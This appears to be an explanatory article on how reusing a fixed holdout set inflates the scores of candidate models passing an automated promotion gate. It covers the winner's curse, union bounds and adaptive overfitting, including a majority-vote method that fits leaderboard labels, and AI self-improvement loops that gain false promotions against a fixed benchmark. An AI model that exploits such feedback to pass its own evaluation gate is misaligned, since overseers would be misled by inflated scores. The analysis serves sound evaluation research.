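# Overfitting a fixed evaluation gate when many candidate models are tested against it

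## Promotion gates, holdout sets and the problem of reuse

A promotion gate is a rule that lets a new machine-learning model (the candidate) replace the model in current use (the incumbent) only if the candidate reaches a set score or improves on the incumbent by a set amount. Organisations that frequently retrain their models tend to automate the rule, so that a program scores each submitted candidate and puts it into service if it passes.

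Under continuous integration, a long-standing practice in software engineering, every change to a program must pass a fixed set of tests before it reaches users. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic et al., 2021) applies this practice to models. In its example, a new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, with a tolerance of one point. A measured improvement above three points passes and one below one point fails. For anything in between, the operator must choose in advance whether to risk a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection. Tests of ordinary code seldom need this middle range because they usually give the same result every time, whereas a model's score depends partly on which examples happened to be in the test.

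### Measured score and true performance

Those examples come from a holdout set, which is labelled data (inputs with their correct answers) that developers keep out of training. A model can score perfectly on its training examples by storing the answers, so that score doesn't show how well it will do on new examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace what may be the first use of this split to early work on character recognition, in which Woody Bledsoe used characters from 40 writers for training and from another 10 for testing, and got about 60 percent of the test characters wrong.

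The holdout items represent a population, which is all the photographs, transactions or questions that the model will face in use. A model's measured score is its average result on the holdout set, and its true performance is its average result over the whole population. Only the measured score can be observed. The two usually differ, even when the gate is run properly, because a random sample rarely matches its population exactly. A model that is right on 90 percent of the population might well get 87 or 93 items right in a random sample of 100.

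Statisticians call this scatter sampling error, and the standard error gives its typical size. For an accuracy it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true performance and *n* is the number of items in the holdout set. About two samples in three give a measured score within one standard error of the true performance, and about 95 in 100 give one within two. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as much data. Data for the holdout set also has to come from somewhere: course notes from Oberlin College point out that, out of a fixed stock, a larger share for testing leaves less for training.

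### A gate with 10,000 items

Suppose a holdout set has 10,000 items, and a model either passes or fails each one. The incumbent's true performance is 90 percent. The gate promotes any candidate that scores at least 91 percent, or 9,100 items correct.

The standard error for a model at 90 percent is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, which is 0.3 percentage points, or 30 items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give a 95 percent confidence interval of at most one point either way for any accuracy measured on 10,000 items, and a narrower one for high accuracies. At 90 percent it is about 0.6 points either way. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent will get 9,000 items right on average, so the bar is 100 items, or about 3.3 standard errors, above its expected score. One such candidate, tested once, would almost never clear it. But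 a candidate whose true performance is exactly 91 percent passes only about half the time.

A false promotion is the promotion of a candidate that is not truly better than the incumbent. If the incumbent's true performance is below 90.2 percent, a candidate with a true performance of 90.2 percent that scores 91 by luck is a genuine promotion, though a disappointing one. Operators who want a stricter definition can set a minimum worthwhile gain and count a promotion as false unless the true improvement exceeds it.

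### Three sources of false promotion

The reassurance in the last few paragraphs depends on the model and the test sample being chosen independently. Raschka's lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2* give this as the condition for test error to be an unbiased estimate of true error. In practice, it means that somebody fixed the model before using the test data. The 10,000 items are then a random draw with respect to the model, and its lucky and unlucky items balance out on average.

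The guarantee extends to many models if all of them are fixed beforehand. Hardt and Recht show that with *k* fixed models and *n* items, the largest error among the *k* measured scores grows only in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). Going from 10 models to 10,000 roughly doubles it. If the number of candidates were the only problem, a somewhat higher promotion threshold would solve it.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the modifications that score well on a fixed benchmark. They separate three sources of false promotion. One is choosing the best of several candidates in the same round. The winner tends to be a model that was lucky in its items, so its score overstates its true performance, an effect known as selection by luck, or the winner's curse. If eight candidates all had a true performance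 of 90 percent and their errors were independent, the best of the eight would score about 90.4 percent on average in the 10,000-item example. Testing over many rounds is a separate source, even when each round has a single candidate. If a test wrongly passes one worthless candidate in twenty, it is more likely than not to pass at least one in fourteen tries.

Sun and colleagues note that selection within a round and repeated testing would both be problems even with new data in every round. Standard statistical corrections address them by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests rises.

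The remaining source, called adaptive dependence, arises only because the gate reuses the same data. In an adaptive search, later candidates depend on the results of earlier ones on the same holdout set. Almost all model development is adaptive, since developers keep changes that raise the score and build on them. Suppose an adaptive search tries a change that has no effect on true performance. On the holdout set, the change happens to turn 30 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, a net gain of ten, so the search keeps it. If the search finds ten such changes and their gains add up, the candidate gets 9,100 items right and the gate promotes it, though its true performance is still 90 percent.

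No step there involves cheating, and nobody has looked at a holdout item, but the final candidate now depends partly on the holdout set. The search kept the candidate's ten changes because they did well on these 10,000 items, so the items are no longer a random sample independent of the candidate, and the textbook guarantee does not apply. Counting the tests does not fix this, because the count includes only the candidates that the search submitted and leaves out the far more numerous ones it might have submitted had earlier results been different. The result can be adaptive overfitting, a gap between measured score and true performance caused by an adaptive search reusing the holdout set. REUSE, a procedure that Sun and colleagues propose, reports to the search only which candidate, if any, won promotion, and budgets for every possible sequence of such decisions.

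Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook in which Richard Duda and Peter Hart describe a classifier refined many times using repeated tests on the same data. Duda and Hart call this "training on the testing data" and remark that it often escapes notice until new test samples arrive. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) recalls a related problem in statistics, Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst uses the data to pick out promising variables, fits a model to those variables on the same data, and then reads off a standard significance level that ignores this selection. The usual advice is to lock the test data away and use it once. Renggli and colleagues repeat this advice and suggest hiding the test set from developers completely as an alternative, but concede that both are often impractical in real development environments. Hardt and Recht observe that popular test sets are often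 used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

### Faults that resemble adaptive overfitting

Operators usually suspect overfitting when a promoted model does worse in deployment than they expected from its score. Several unrelated problems cause the same drop, and they need different fixes.

The population may have changed. Customers, cameras and vocabulary all drift, and a holdout set collected two years ago describes the world of two years ago. Renggli and colleagues use the name concept shift for any change over time in the distribution the data come from. A candidate can then do badly in use although it was the only model the gate ever scored. Recht and colleagues set out the bookkeeping. Let *L* be an error rate, *S* the old test set from population *D*, and *S′* a newly collected test set from population *D′*. Then

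$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The difference *L<sub>S</sub>* − *L<sub>D</sub>* is the adaptivity gap, which repeated tuning on the old test set can inflate. The difference *L<sub>D</sub>* − *L<sub>D′</sub>* measures how much harder or easier the new population is for this model. The difference *L<sub>D′</sub>* − *L<sub>S′</sub>* is sampling error in the new test set, which had no influence on the model. One model's drop in score is not enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the change of population, so it is easy to blame whichever cause one already suspected. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a widely used image-classification benchmark, they found large drops and attributed them mainly to the change of population.

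Leakage occurs when holdout items, or near copies of them, are in the training data. It inflates even the first candidate's score, before any search or feedback, because the model has already seen the answers. Adaptive overfitting can happen while the items stay secret, because the gate's results reveal information about them. Restricting what the gate reveals therefore does not fix leakage. For models that companies train on text from the web, the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) ranks leakage as the most important pitfall in evaluation, and treats test data as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that standard, an operator who scores candidates through an outside company's servers would have a leaked holdout set after the first test.

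A faulty scoring program is the hardest of these to catch with more data. Some faults are errors in the labels. Renggli and colleagues show a picture of a pie in ImageNet's validation set labelled "pizza". Others lie in how the program combines results. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an "inversion", where a single overall number favours the worse of two candidates because the higher scorer gains points while damaging an important part of the problem. In the 10,000-item example, a candidate might gain 150 common items and lose 50 rare and important ones. It would score 91 percent and pass. New items from the same population, scored by the same program, would again give it about 91, so the fault would not show up as a gap between the two scores. Automation alone does not fix this. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that tuned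 models against one fixed metric. The agent could change training settings but not the evaluation, and it never questioned the metric. Reporting extra metrics and having people check between runs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### What automated search changes

Evaluation sets were reused slowly when people did the searching for better models. Hardt and Recht report that the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams in nearly three years, or about 40 a day. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, a small language model proposed up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, so one unattended run could test 1,600 candidates on the same evaluation set, with each round building on earlier decisions. Under the worst of the promotion rules they compared, 20.7 percent of promotions brought no improvement on 50,000 separate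 items. That figure combines all three sources of false promotion. A rule that corrected only for the number of comparisons, and ignored adaptive dependence, made no false promotions in the same experiments, but with 2,000 evaluation items it also rejected most of the real progress.

It therefore remains unclear how much of the danger in a heavily used gate comes from adaptive overfitting and how much from chance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) starts from the same puzzle of why many benchmarks have stayed informative when adaptive reuse should have ruined them. Anyone running a gate needs to know how far the latest promoted model's score might exceed its true performance, given the number of candidates tested, the feedback they received and the size of the holdout set, and what it would take to keep that gap small.

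## Estimating how many candidates pass by luck

The number of lucky passes is easiest to estimate when there is no feedback. Suppose a team lists 10,000 training configurations, trains a model from each, and only then scores all the models on the holdout set. No candidate depends on another's result, so adaptive overfitting cannot occur and any false promotion comes from chance. The expected number of lucky passes then depends only on the standard error, the threshold and the number of candidates.

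### Worthless candidates that pass

In the 10,000-item example, with the incumbent at 90 percent and the bar at 91 percent, a candidate no better than the incumbent has to score 3.33 standard errors above its true performance to pass. The probability of this is 0.00043, or about 4 in 10,000, under the normal curve, which approximates the scatter of scores well at this size.

If *k* such candidates have independent errors and each passes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one passes is

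$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A single candidate is very unlikely to pass by luck, but the chance that at least one does is about 35 percent for 1,000 candidates and about 99 percent for 10,000. Among 10,000 candidates, the expected number of lucky passes is 4.3.

Treating the candidates as independent is a simplification, because they are all tested on the same items. Two models that make nearly the same mistakes will pass or fail together, so a group of similar candidates acts like a smaller number of independent ones. The expected number of lucky passes is still 4.3, but the passes come in clumps, so more runs have none.

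### What share of promotions are false

Four lucky passes matter little if the gate also promotes hundreds of real improvements, but they matter more if it promotes only a few. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 has a true performance of 91.5 percent, 1.5 points better than the incumbent, and the rest are no better than the incumbent. Of 10,000 candidates, 10 are real improvements, and each has about a 96 percent chance of passing. About 4 of the other 9,990 also pass, so the gate promotes roughly 14 candidates, and about three in ten of those promotions are false.

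The share of promotions that are false depends heavily on how often the search produces a real improvement. If only 1 candidate in 10,000 is a real improvement, about four in five of the same gate's promotions are false. If 1 in 100 is, the false share drops to about 4 percent. Promotions can therefore become less reliable even when the gate and the data stay the same, because the team has used up the easy improvements.

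In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions, and scored every rewrite on 600 items not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On a question-classification task, 75 to 100 percent of first-round candidates beat the original. In later rounds, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they would replace.

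A candidate's measured score helps identify which promotions to distrust. Lucky passes cluster just above the bar, at 91.1 on average, while the scores of good candidates centre on 91.5. With 1 good candidate in 1,000, a model that scores exactly 91.0 is worthless about 19 times in 20, and one that scores 91.3 is good by odds of about ten to one. Raising the bar from 91.0 to 91.2 cuts the expected number of lucky passes from 4.3 to 0.3 and still lets through between eight and nine of the ten good candidates. The false share in this example falls from about 30 percent to about 4 percent. The reduction is this large because good candidates typically score well above the bar. If they were only 0.5 points better than the incumbent, most of them would fail at either setting.

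### How far luck lifts the best score

Many teams have no fixed bar and take the best candidate in the batch. The relevant quantity is then the expected maximum, the average value of the highest of *k* random errors. For errors that follow a standard normal curve, Hu and Tang give 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The expected maximum reaches about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. With a standard error of 0.3 points, 3.85 corresponds to about 1.2 points. If 10,000 candidates offer no improvement and all have a true performance of 90 percent, the best will therefore score about 91.2 percent on average.

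The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. In the example, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only about 0.2 points of luck. Textbooks often approximate the expected maximum by √(2 ln *k*), but Hu and Tang warn that this holds only for large *k*. At *k* = 4 the approximation gives 1.67, well above the correct 1.03.

The figure of 1.2 points is for candidates that are all equally good. When their true performances differ, the winner usually wins partly on merit, and luck accounts for less of its lead. If true performance varies across candidates with standard deviation *s*, and each measured score has a standard error *e*, Hu and Tang's model gives the winner's average overstatement as

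$$\kappa_k \cdot \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where κ<sub>k</sub> is the expected maximum for *k* candidates. With *s* = 0 and *e* = 0.3 this is the same 1.2 points. With *s* = 1 point it falls to about 0.3.

An operator can estimate *s* from the gate's log, because the variance of the measured scores is roughly *s*² + *e*². Suppose the log contains 10,000 scores with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If *e* is 0.3 points, then *s*² is 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.16, so *s* is 0.4 points. The best score should then be about 91.9 percent, and the formula gives an overstatement of about 0.7 points. The best estimate of the winner's true performance is therefore about 91.2 percent. The operator only needs to keep every score, including those of rejected candidates.

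Hu and Tang tested a version of this correction on their logs. With only 16 selection items, the winners' measured advantages averaged 5.0 points higher than their advantages on the held-out items. Shrinking the measured advantages by the estimated share of noise reduced the gap to 0.6 points. However, the estimate from a single run was imprecise, and the normal-curve version of the model was too optimistic when a few candidates were extremely bad, because those candidates widen the spread without making the winner's measured advantage more reliable. It is therefore better to drop obviously broken candidates before estimating *s*.

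*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by following scores as the number of items grows. The upward bias grows while the models' scores are close and almost stops growing once one model has a clear lead.

If all candidates have equal standard errors and nothing else distinguishes them, the one with the highest measured score is still the best bet. The mistake is to quote that score as the model's performance or to use it as the bar for the next candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates two questions that people often confuse, namely how far the winner's estimate lies from its own true value and how far it lies from the true value of the best option.

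### The union bound

The expected maximum is an average, and the actual maximum from luck will exceed it in about half of all runs. Someone approving a gate may prefer a margin that holds with a stated probability. The usual method combines Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of *n* bounded results is far from its true mean, with the union bound, which limits the chance of at least one of several events to the sum of their separate chances.

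Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, give the result for *k* classifiers that somebody fixed independently of the data:

$$\Pr\{\text{some measured score is off by more than } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

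With *k* = 10,000, *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 12.9 and ε is 0.025. So with at least 95 percent probability, all 10,000 measured scores are within about 2.5 percentage points of the candidates' true performance.

| Worthless candidates tested | Expected lucky passes at 91% | Chance of at least one | Average best score | Union-bound margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.04% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
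| 100 | 0.04 | 4% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 35% | 91.0% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 99% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 43 | over 99.9% | 91.3% | 2.8 |

The margin of 2.5 points is about twice the 1.2 points of average luck, mainly because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that the models are right 90 percent of the time. It has to hold even when accuracy is near 50 percent, where scores vary most. Bertran and colleagues report that a version of the bound for right-or-wrong results can be up to about twice as tight when accuracy is far from 50 percent. The normal approximation gives a similar result, a margin of about 1.3 points. To keep the chance of any lucky pass among 10,000 candidates at 5 percent, each candidate may have a chance of only 5 in a million, which takes a margin of 4.4 standard errors.

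The textbook bound sets the bar at 92.5 percent, 2.5 points above the incumbent, which would reject practically every candidate whose true performance is 91.5 percent. A bar at 91.3 percent would pass about three-quarters of them, with the same 5 percent limit on the chance that any candidate passes by luck.

Unlike the simpler arithmetic, the bound doesn't assume that the candidates' errors are independent, so it holds for 10,000 near-copies of one model as well as for 10,000 unrelated models. A better proof could not remove the error that comes from testing many candidates, because Blum and Hardt prove that no method of estimating the best true score can avoid a worst-case error of order √(log *k* / *n*), even when the candidates are fixed beforehand.

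### A fixed bar or the best score so far

In the example so far, the bar stays at 91 percent after each promotion, so a worthless candidate can replace a better model. The gate promotes about 14 of the 10,000 candidates, and each replaces the one before. If the good and worthless candidates arrive in random order, the last one promoted has about a 30 percent chance of being worthless. The final model would then have a true performance of 90 percent, even though the gate had earlier promoted one at 91.5 percent, and the log would record every promotion as a pass.

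The common alternative is to require each candidate to beat the best score so far, so a lucky 91.1 can no longer displace a model that scored 91.5. But without a minimum margin, candidates can still set new records by luck. Suppose the gate scores the incumbent and then 10,000 candidates, all with a true performance of exactly 90 percent. The first candidate has a one-in-two chance of beating the incumbent, the second has a one-in-three chance of setting a new record, the third one in four, and so on. These chances add up to about 8.8, so around nine candidates will set a new record, about four of them among the first 100. The best measured score will rise by more than a point with no change in true performance.

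After such a run, the bar is at about 91.16. A candidate with a true performance of 90.6, a real improvement of 0.6 points, would have passed a bar of 90 about 98 times in 100, but it passes the new bar only about 3 times in 100. Even a candidate with a true performance of 91 passes only about 3 times in 10. Selection by luck therefore promotes a model with no real improvement and then blocks better ones. The blocking is harder to notice because a gate that rejects everything looks strict. A paired comparison, which counts only the items on which the two models differ, is less noisy, but it still includes the incumbent's luck on those items.

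Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in and looked for it in loops where a language model wrote four rewrites of an instruction per round and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. After 11 to 20 rounds, the current instruction's score on the selection set was inflated by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256, relative to the start of the loop. Rewrites that beat an already selected instruction also overstated their gains by less than predicted for fresh items (5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 items), as expected if the current instruction's luck acted as a hidden threshold. It is less clear whether this threshold blocked real improvements. Few late rewrites were better than the current instruction, and drawing new selection items every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three runs. Each rewrite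 also started from the last accepted instruction, so it could inherit some of that instruction's luck, which candidates fixed in advance cannot.

The same problem arises when optimising noisy systems. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Loss Measurements* (Zhou and Jiang, 2026) studies a search that draws random candidates and keeps any that measure better than the current one. Because of noise, the search sometimes accepts worse candidates. Zhou and Jiang restore convergence by averaging more measurements and by requiring a positive margin that shrinks as the measurements become more precise. They also describe methods that remeasure the current candidate for every comparison, so that a lucky earlier measurement doesn't carry over. On a fixed holdout set, remeasuring usually does nothing, because a model that gives the same answers to the same items gets the same score, so removing the effect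 of luck requires new items.

A gate can also combine the two rules, as in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a paper on automated strategy discovery. There, a candidate becomes the incumbent only if it beats the best so far and clears a separate bar that rises with the number of trials. At the end of the run, the program checks the winner again against the final, highest bar, and reports "no certifiable discovery" if it fails. The second check matters because a candidate that passed early faced a bar set for far fewer trials. It also gives a team a reason to stop when the search no longer finds better candidates, because every further trial raises the bar that the current winner must meet. When a gate puts models straight into service, the operator needs to keep an earlier incumbent to restore if the winner fails the final check.

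### Selection by luck in model tuning

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured these effects for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. On each dataset, a program adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its error in cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. The cross-validation error fell at every step, but the true error, which they could compute because they had written the process that generated the data, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

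They then compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version on 13 real benchmarks. The flexible version, which had a separate setting for every input variable, usually scored better on the tuning criterion but worse on test data, because the extra settings gave it more ways to score well by luck. On a heart-disease dataset, its test error was 22.8 percent, against 16.7 percent for the simple version.

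Cawley and Talbot's last experiment comes closest to the problem of a gate. They compared choosing settings on all the data before splitting it to estimate performance, as some researchers had done, with choosing the settings afresh inside each split. The first method gave the lower error on all 13 benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, although there were only two settings to choose. In many cases the bias was about as large as the differences between competing algorithms, so a researcher's ranking of the algorithms could have reflected the bias. The program that chose the settings used earlier results to decide what to try next, so these figures mix luck with adaptive overfitting. The datasets were also small, with at most 1,300 training examples.

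*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) isolates the effect of luck more cleanly. It reanalyses seven large studies in which the search tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so no candidate depended on an earlier score. Each study also recorded performance on separate test data. The paper defines overtuning as the test error of the final choice minus the lowest test error among all configurations that ranked first at some point during the run. Overtuning is positive only if the search replaced a first-place model with one that had higher test error. Score inflation is a separate problem, and it doesn't affect the choice if every candidate's score is inflated equally.

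Runs can be compared by dividing overtuning by the largest improvement over the first configuration that any first-placed configuration had made on the test data. About 60 percent of runs showed no overtuning, and 70 percent lost less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10 percent, the final choice was worse than the first configuration. These shares exclude the runs in which tuning barely helped, about 38.5 percent of the total, because the ratio is unstable there. The shares also vary a good deal between studies. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some and over 15 percent showed severe overtuning.

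One of the seven studies included 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, which let Schneider and colleagues separate the causes of overtuning. Using datasets of 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning, and repeated cross-validation also reduced them. Trying more configurations raised the odds, but each additional one added less, much as the expected maximum flattens out. Searches that learned from earlier scores overtuned slightly more often than random searches, but by a smaller amount when they did. The validation sets in the simplest setup held only 100 to 1,000 examples, so a gate with 10,000 items should do considerably better than these figures, but a gate with 500 should not.

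### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Every calculation above needs the number of candidates, which the person reading a score often does not know. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. The audit drew on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

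To measure how much a second submission can help, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is ordinary random variation, within the site's margin of about 20 points either way on each score. A provider who published only the higher score would still have gained four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

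If the site's margins are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score a little over 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulated gains are larger, but their size is uncertain because its summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants and its main text gives about 50 points for 20. The simulated variants also differed in true skill, so part of the gain came from finding a better model, which is the purpose of selection. Both parts of the gain are unfair to a rival with one submission, but only the part due to luck overstates how good the published model is.

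Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each provider to a stated number of private variants, for example three at a time. A company can undercount its tests in the same way if several teams share a holdout set and submit to the gate only the models that already did well on it. If 20 teams each try 500 models and submit their best, the gate's log shows 20 candidates, and a correction for 20 tests will be far too small. The formulas should use 10,000, which the operator can only know if every scoring run on the holdout set is recorded in the same log.

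## How feedback lets a search fit the holdout set

If nobody uses the scores until every candidate has been tested, the winner benefits only from its own luck on the holdout set. A search that uses the scores as it goes can overfit much more, because it can combine the lucky parts of many candidates into a new one. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with a procedure that uses no training data and raises the holdout score even on a task that no model can solve.

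### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose each of the 10,000 holdout items has one of two labels, and the labels are coin flips that have nothing to do with the inputs. Every model then has a true performance of 50 percent. The search takes four steps:

1. It creates 1,000 candidates that answer every item at random.
2. It submits them all and records their scores.
3. It keeps the candidates that scored above 50 percent.
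4. It submits one more candidate, which gives the majority answer of the kept ones on each item.

The standard error at 50 percent is 0.5 points, or 50 items, so the best of the 1,000 guesses will score about 51.6 percent. A majority vote of the high scorers will score about 57 percent. The search can also use the low scorers by reversing their answers, since a guess that is wrong on 5,040 items is right on those items once reversed. A vote of all 1,000 guesses then scores about 60 percent. On new items, this vote is right half the time, as is everything else the search submitted.

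Blum and Hardt tested the procedure on a simulated competition leaderboard that scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The final submission scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but about 50 percent on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000 labels the leaderboard used.

### Why the inflation grows with the square root of *k*

The 60 percent comes from a small bias in every vote. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors, so a typical guess, reversed if it scores below 50 percent, is right on about 50.4 percent of the holdout items. The right answer to an item therefore gets an average of about 504 of the 1,000 votes, a lead of 8. The lead varies between items with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32 votes. Because the average lead is a quarter of a standard deviation above zero, the majority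 vote is right on about 60 percent of items.

With *k* guesses and *n* items, the average lead is about 0.8 *k*/√*n* votes and its standard deviation is √*k*. The ratio of the two is 0.8 √(*k*/*n*). While *k* is well below *n*, this gives

$$\text{measured score} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The best single guess gains only about √(2 ln *k*) standard errors, so its inflation grows like √(log *k* / *n*). The two rates are close for a handful of candidates but differ greatly for thousands.

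| Random guesses scored | Best single guess | Majority vote of all guesses | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 52.2% | 99.4% | 50% |

The gate's log lists 1,001 candidates, made up of 1,000 guesses and one final vote. For 1,001 candidates fixed in advance, the union bound gives a margin of 2.3 points, but the vote scores 10 points above its true performance. The bound holds for the guesses, which could have been written down before any scoring, but not for the vote, because it depends on the guesses' scores.

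The bound can still cover the last candidate if it counts every candidate that the search might have submitted. Each guess landed either above or below half, so there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible sequences of results, and almost every sequence leads to a different vote. Putting 2<sup>*k*</sup> in place of *k* in the union bound gives a margin of roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2}{2n}}$$

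The logarithm of 2<sup>*k*</sup> is proportional to *k*, so √(log *k* / *n*) becomes √(*k*/*n*). For 1,000 guesses and 10,000 items, the margin is about 19 points, so the majority vote achieves more than half of the worst inflation that 1,000 yes-or-no results could produce. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same counting argument to data analysis in general. If *k* bits can describe everything an analyst has learned from the data, the analyst's next step can take at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> forms.

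### Ordinary development has the same effect

The search had no access to the labels, but each score carried a little information about all 10,000 of them. The vote combined this information, so the final candidate contains a rough copy of the labels. Developers can build such a copy unintentionally, without taking any votes.

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 small changes in turn on the same coin-flip task. Each change reverses the model's answers on one case in a thousand, including a different ten holdout items each time, and the developer keeps it if the holdout score rises. Because the answers are random, the better of the original and reversed versions gets 6.2 of those ten items right on average. After 1,000 tries, the model scores about 62 percent on the holdout set, but its true accuracy is still 50 percent. The inflation again grows like √(*k*/*n*).

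Real tasks are easier than predicting coin flips, but most include some hard cases where a model is effectively guessing. Suppose that on the gate with 10,000 items and a bar of 91 percent, the 90 percent incumbent reliably gets 8,000 items right and guesses between two answers on the other 2,000. A search submits variants that differ only in their guesses on those 2,000 items, then uses their scores to combine them by majority vote. A candidate fixed in advance and no better than the incumbent has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of passing this gate. After 50 scored variants, the combination has an expected score of 91 percent, so it passes about half the time. After 1,000 variants, its expected score is about 94 percent, although its true performance is still 90 percent.

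Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables that were pure noise. To avoid overfitting the training data, the analyst also checked each variable on the holdout set. The analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in both. About a third of noise variables exceed one standard error in any one set by chance, and half of those that do so in both sets have matching signs, so about 500 of the 10,000 survive. The analyst then built a classifier in which 500 selected variables voted. It scored over 63 percent on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent.

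Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also use the same data to choose the variables and score the result. Their other examples of adaptive reuse are tuning hyperparameters, deciding when to stop training, choosing models for an ensemble, and any decision by a person who has seen earlier results.

Small holdout sets make the problem worse. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) split brain-imaging data from 628 participants in an Alzheimer's study into three roughly equal parts for training, a public leaderboard and final scoring. They shuffled the cognitive test scores to be predicted, so no imaging feature could be useful. They then submitted a separate model for each of 300 features and combined the features with the best leaderboard results into one model. As the number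 of combined features rose from 1 to 30, the error on the leaderboard fell and the error on the final data rose. They note that competitors may exploit chance fluctuations in this way "willingly or inadvertently".

### The limit of about *n*² queries

Instead of reporting exact scores, a gate could, for example, add random noise to them or withhold some. Theorists have studied the limits of such methods by treating each score as the answer to a statistical query, which asks for the average of some quantity over the whole population, such as how often a candidate is right. The method has *n* random items and must answer each query to within a set tolerance of the true value, whatever the analyst asks next.

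If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, plain averages on the holdout set can answer almost exponentially many queries in *n*. If the analyst chooses queries based on earlier answers, exact scores become badly wrong after about *n* queries, as the 78.8 percent in the table illustrates. Adding noise to the scores raises the limit to about *n*² queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for much more than *n*³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this bound to about *n*², which matches the limit for adding noise.

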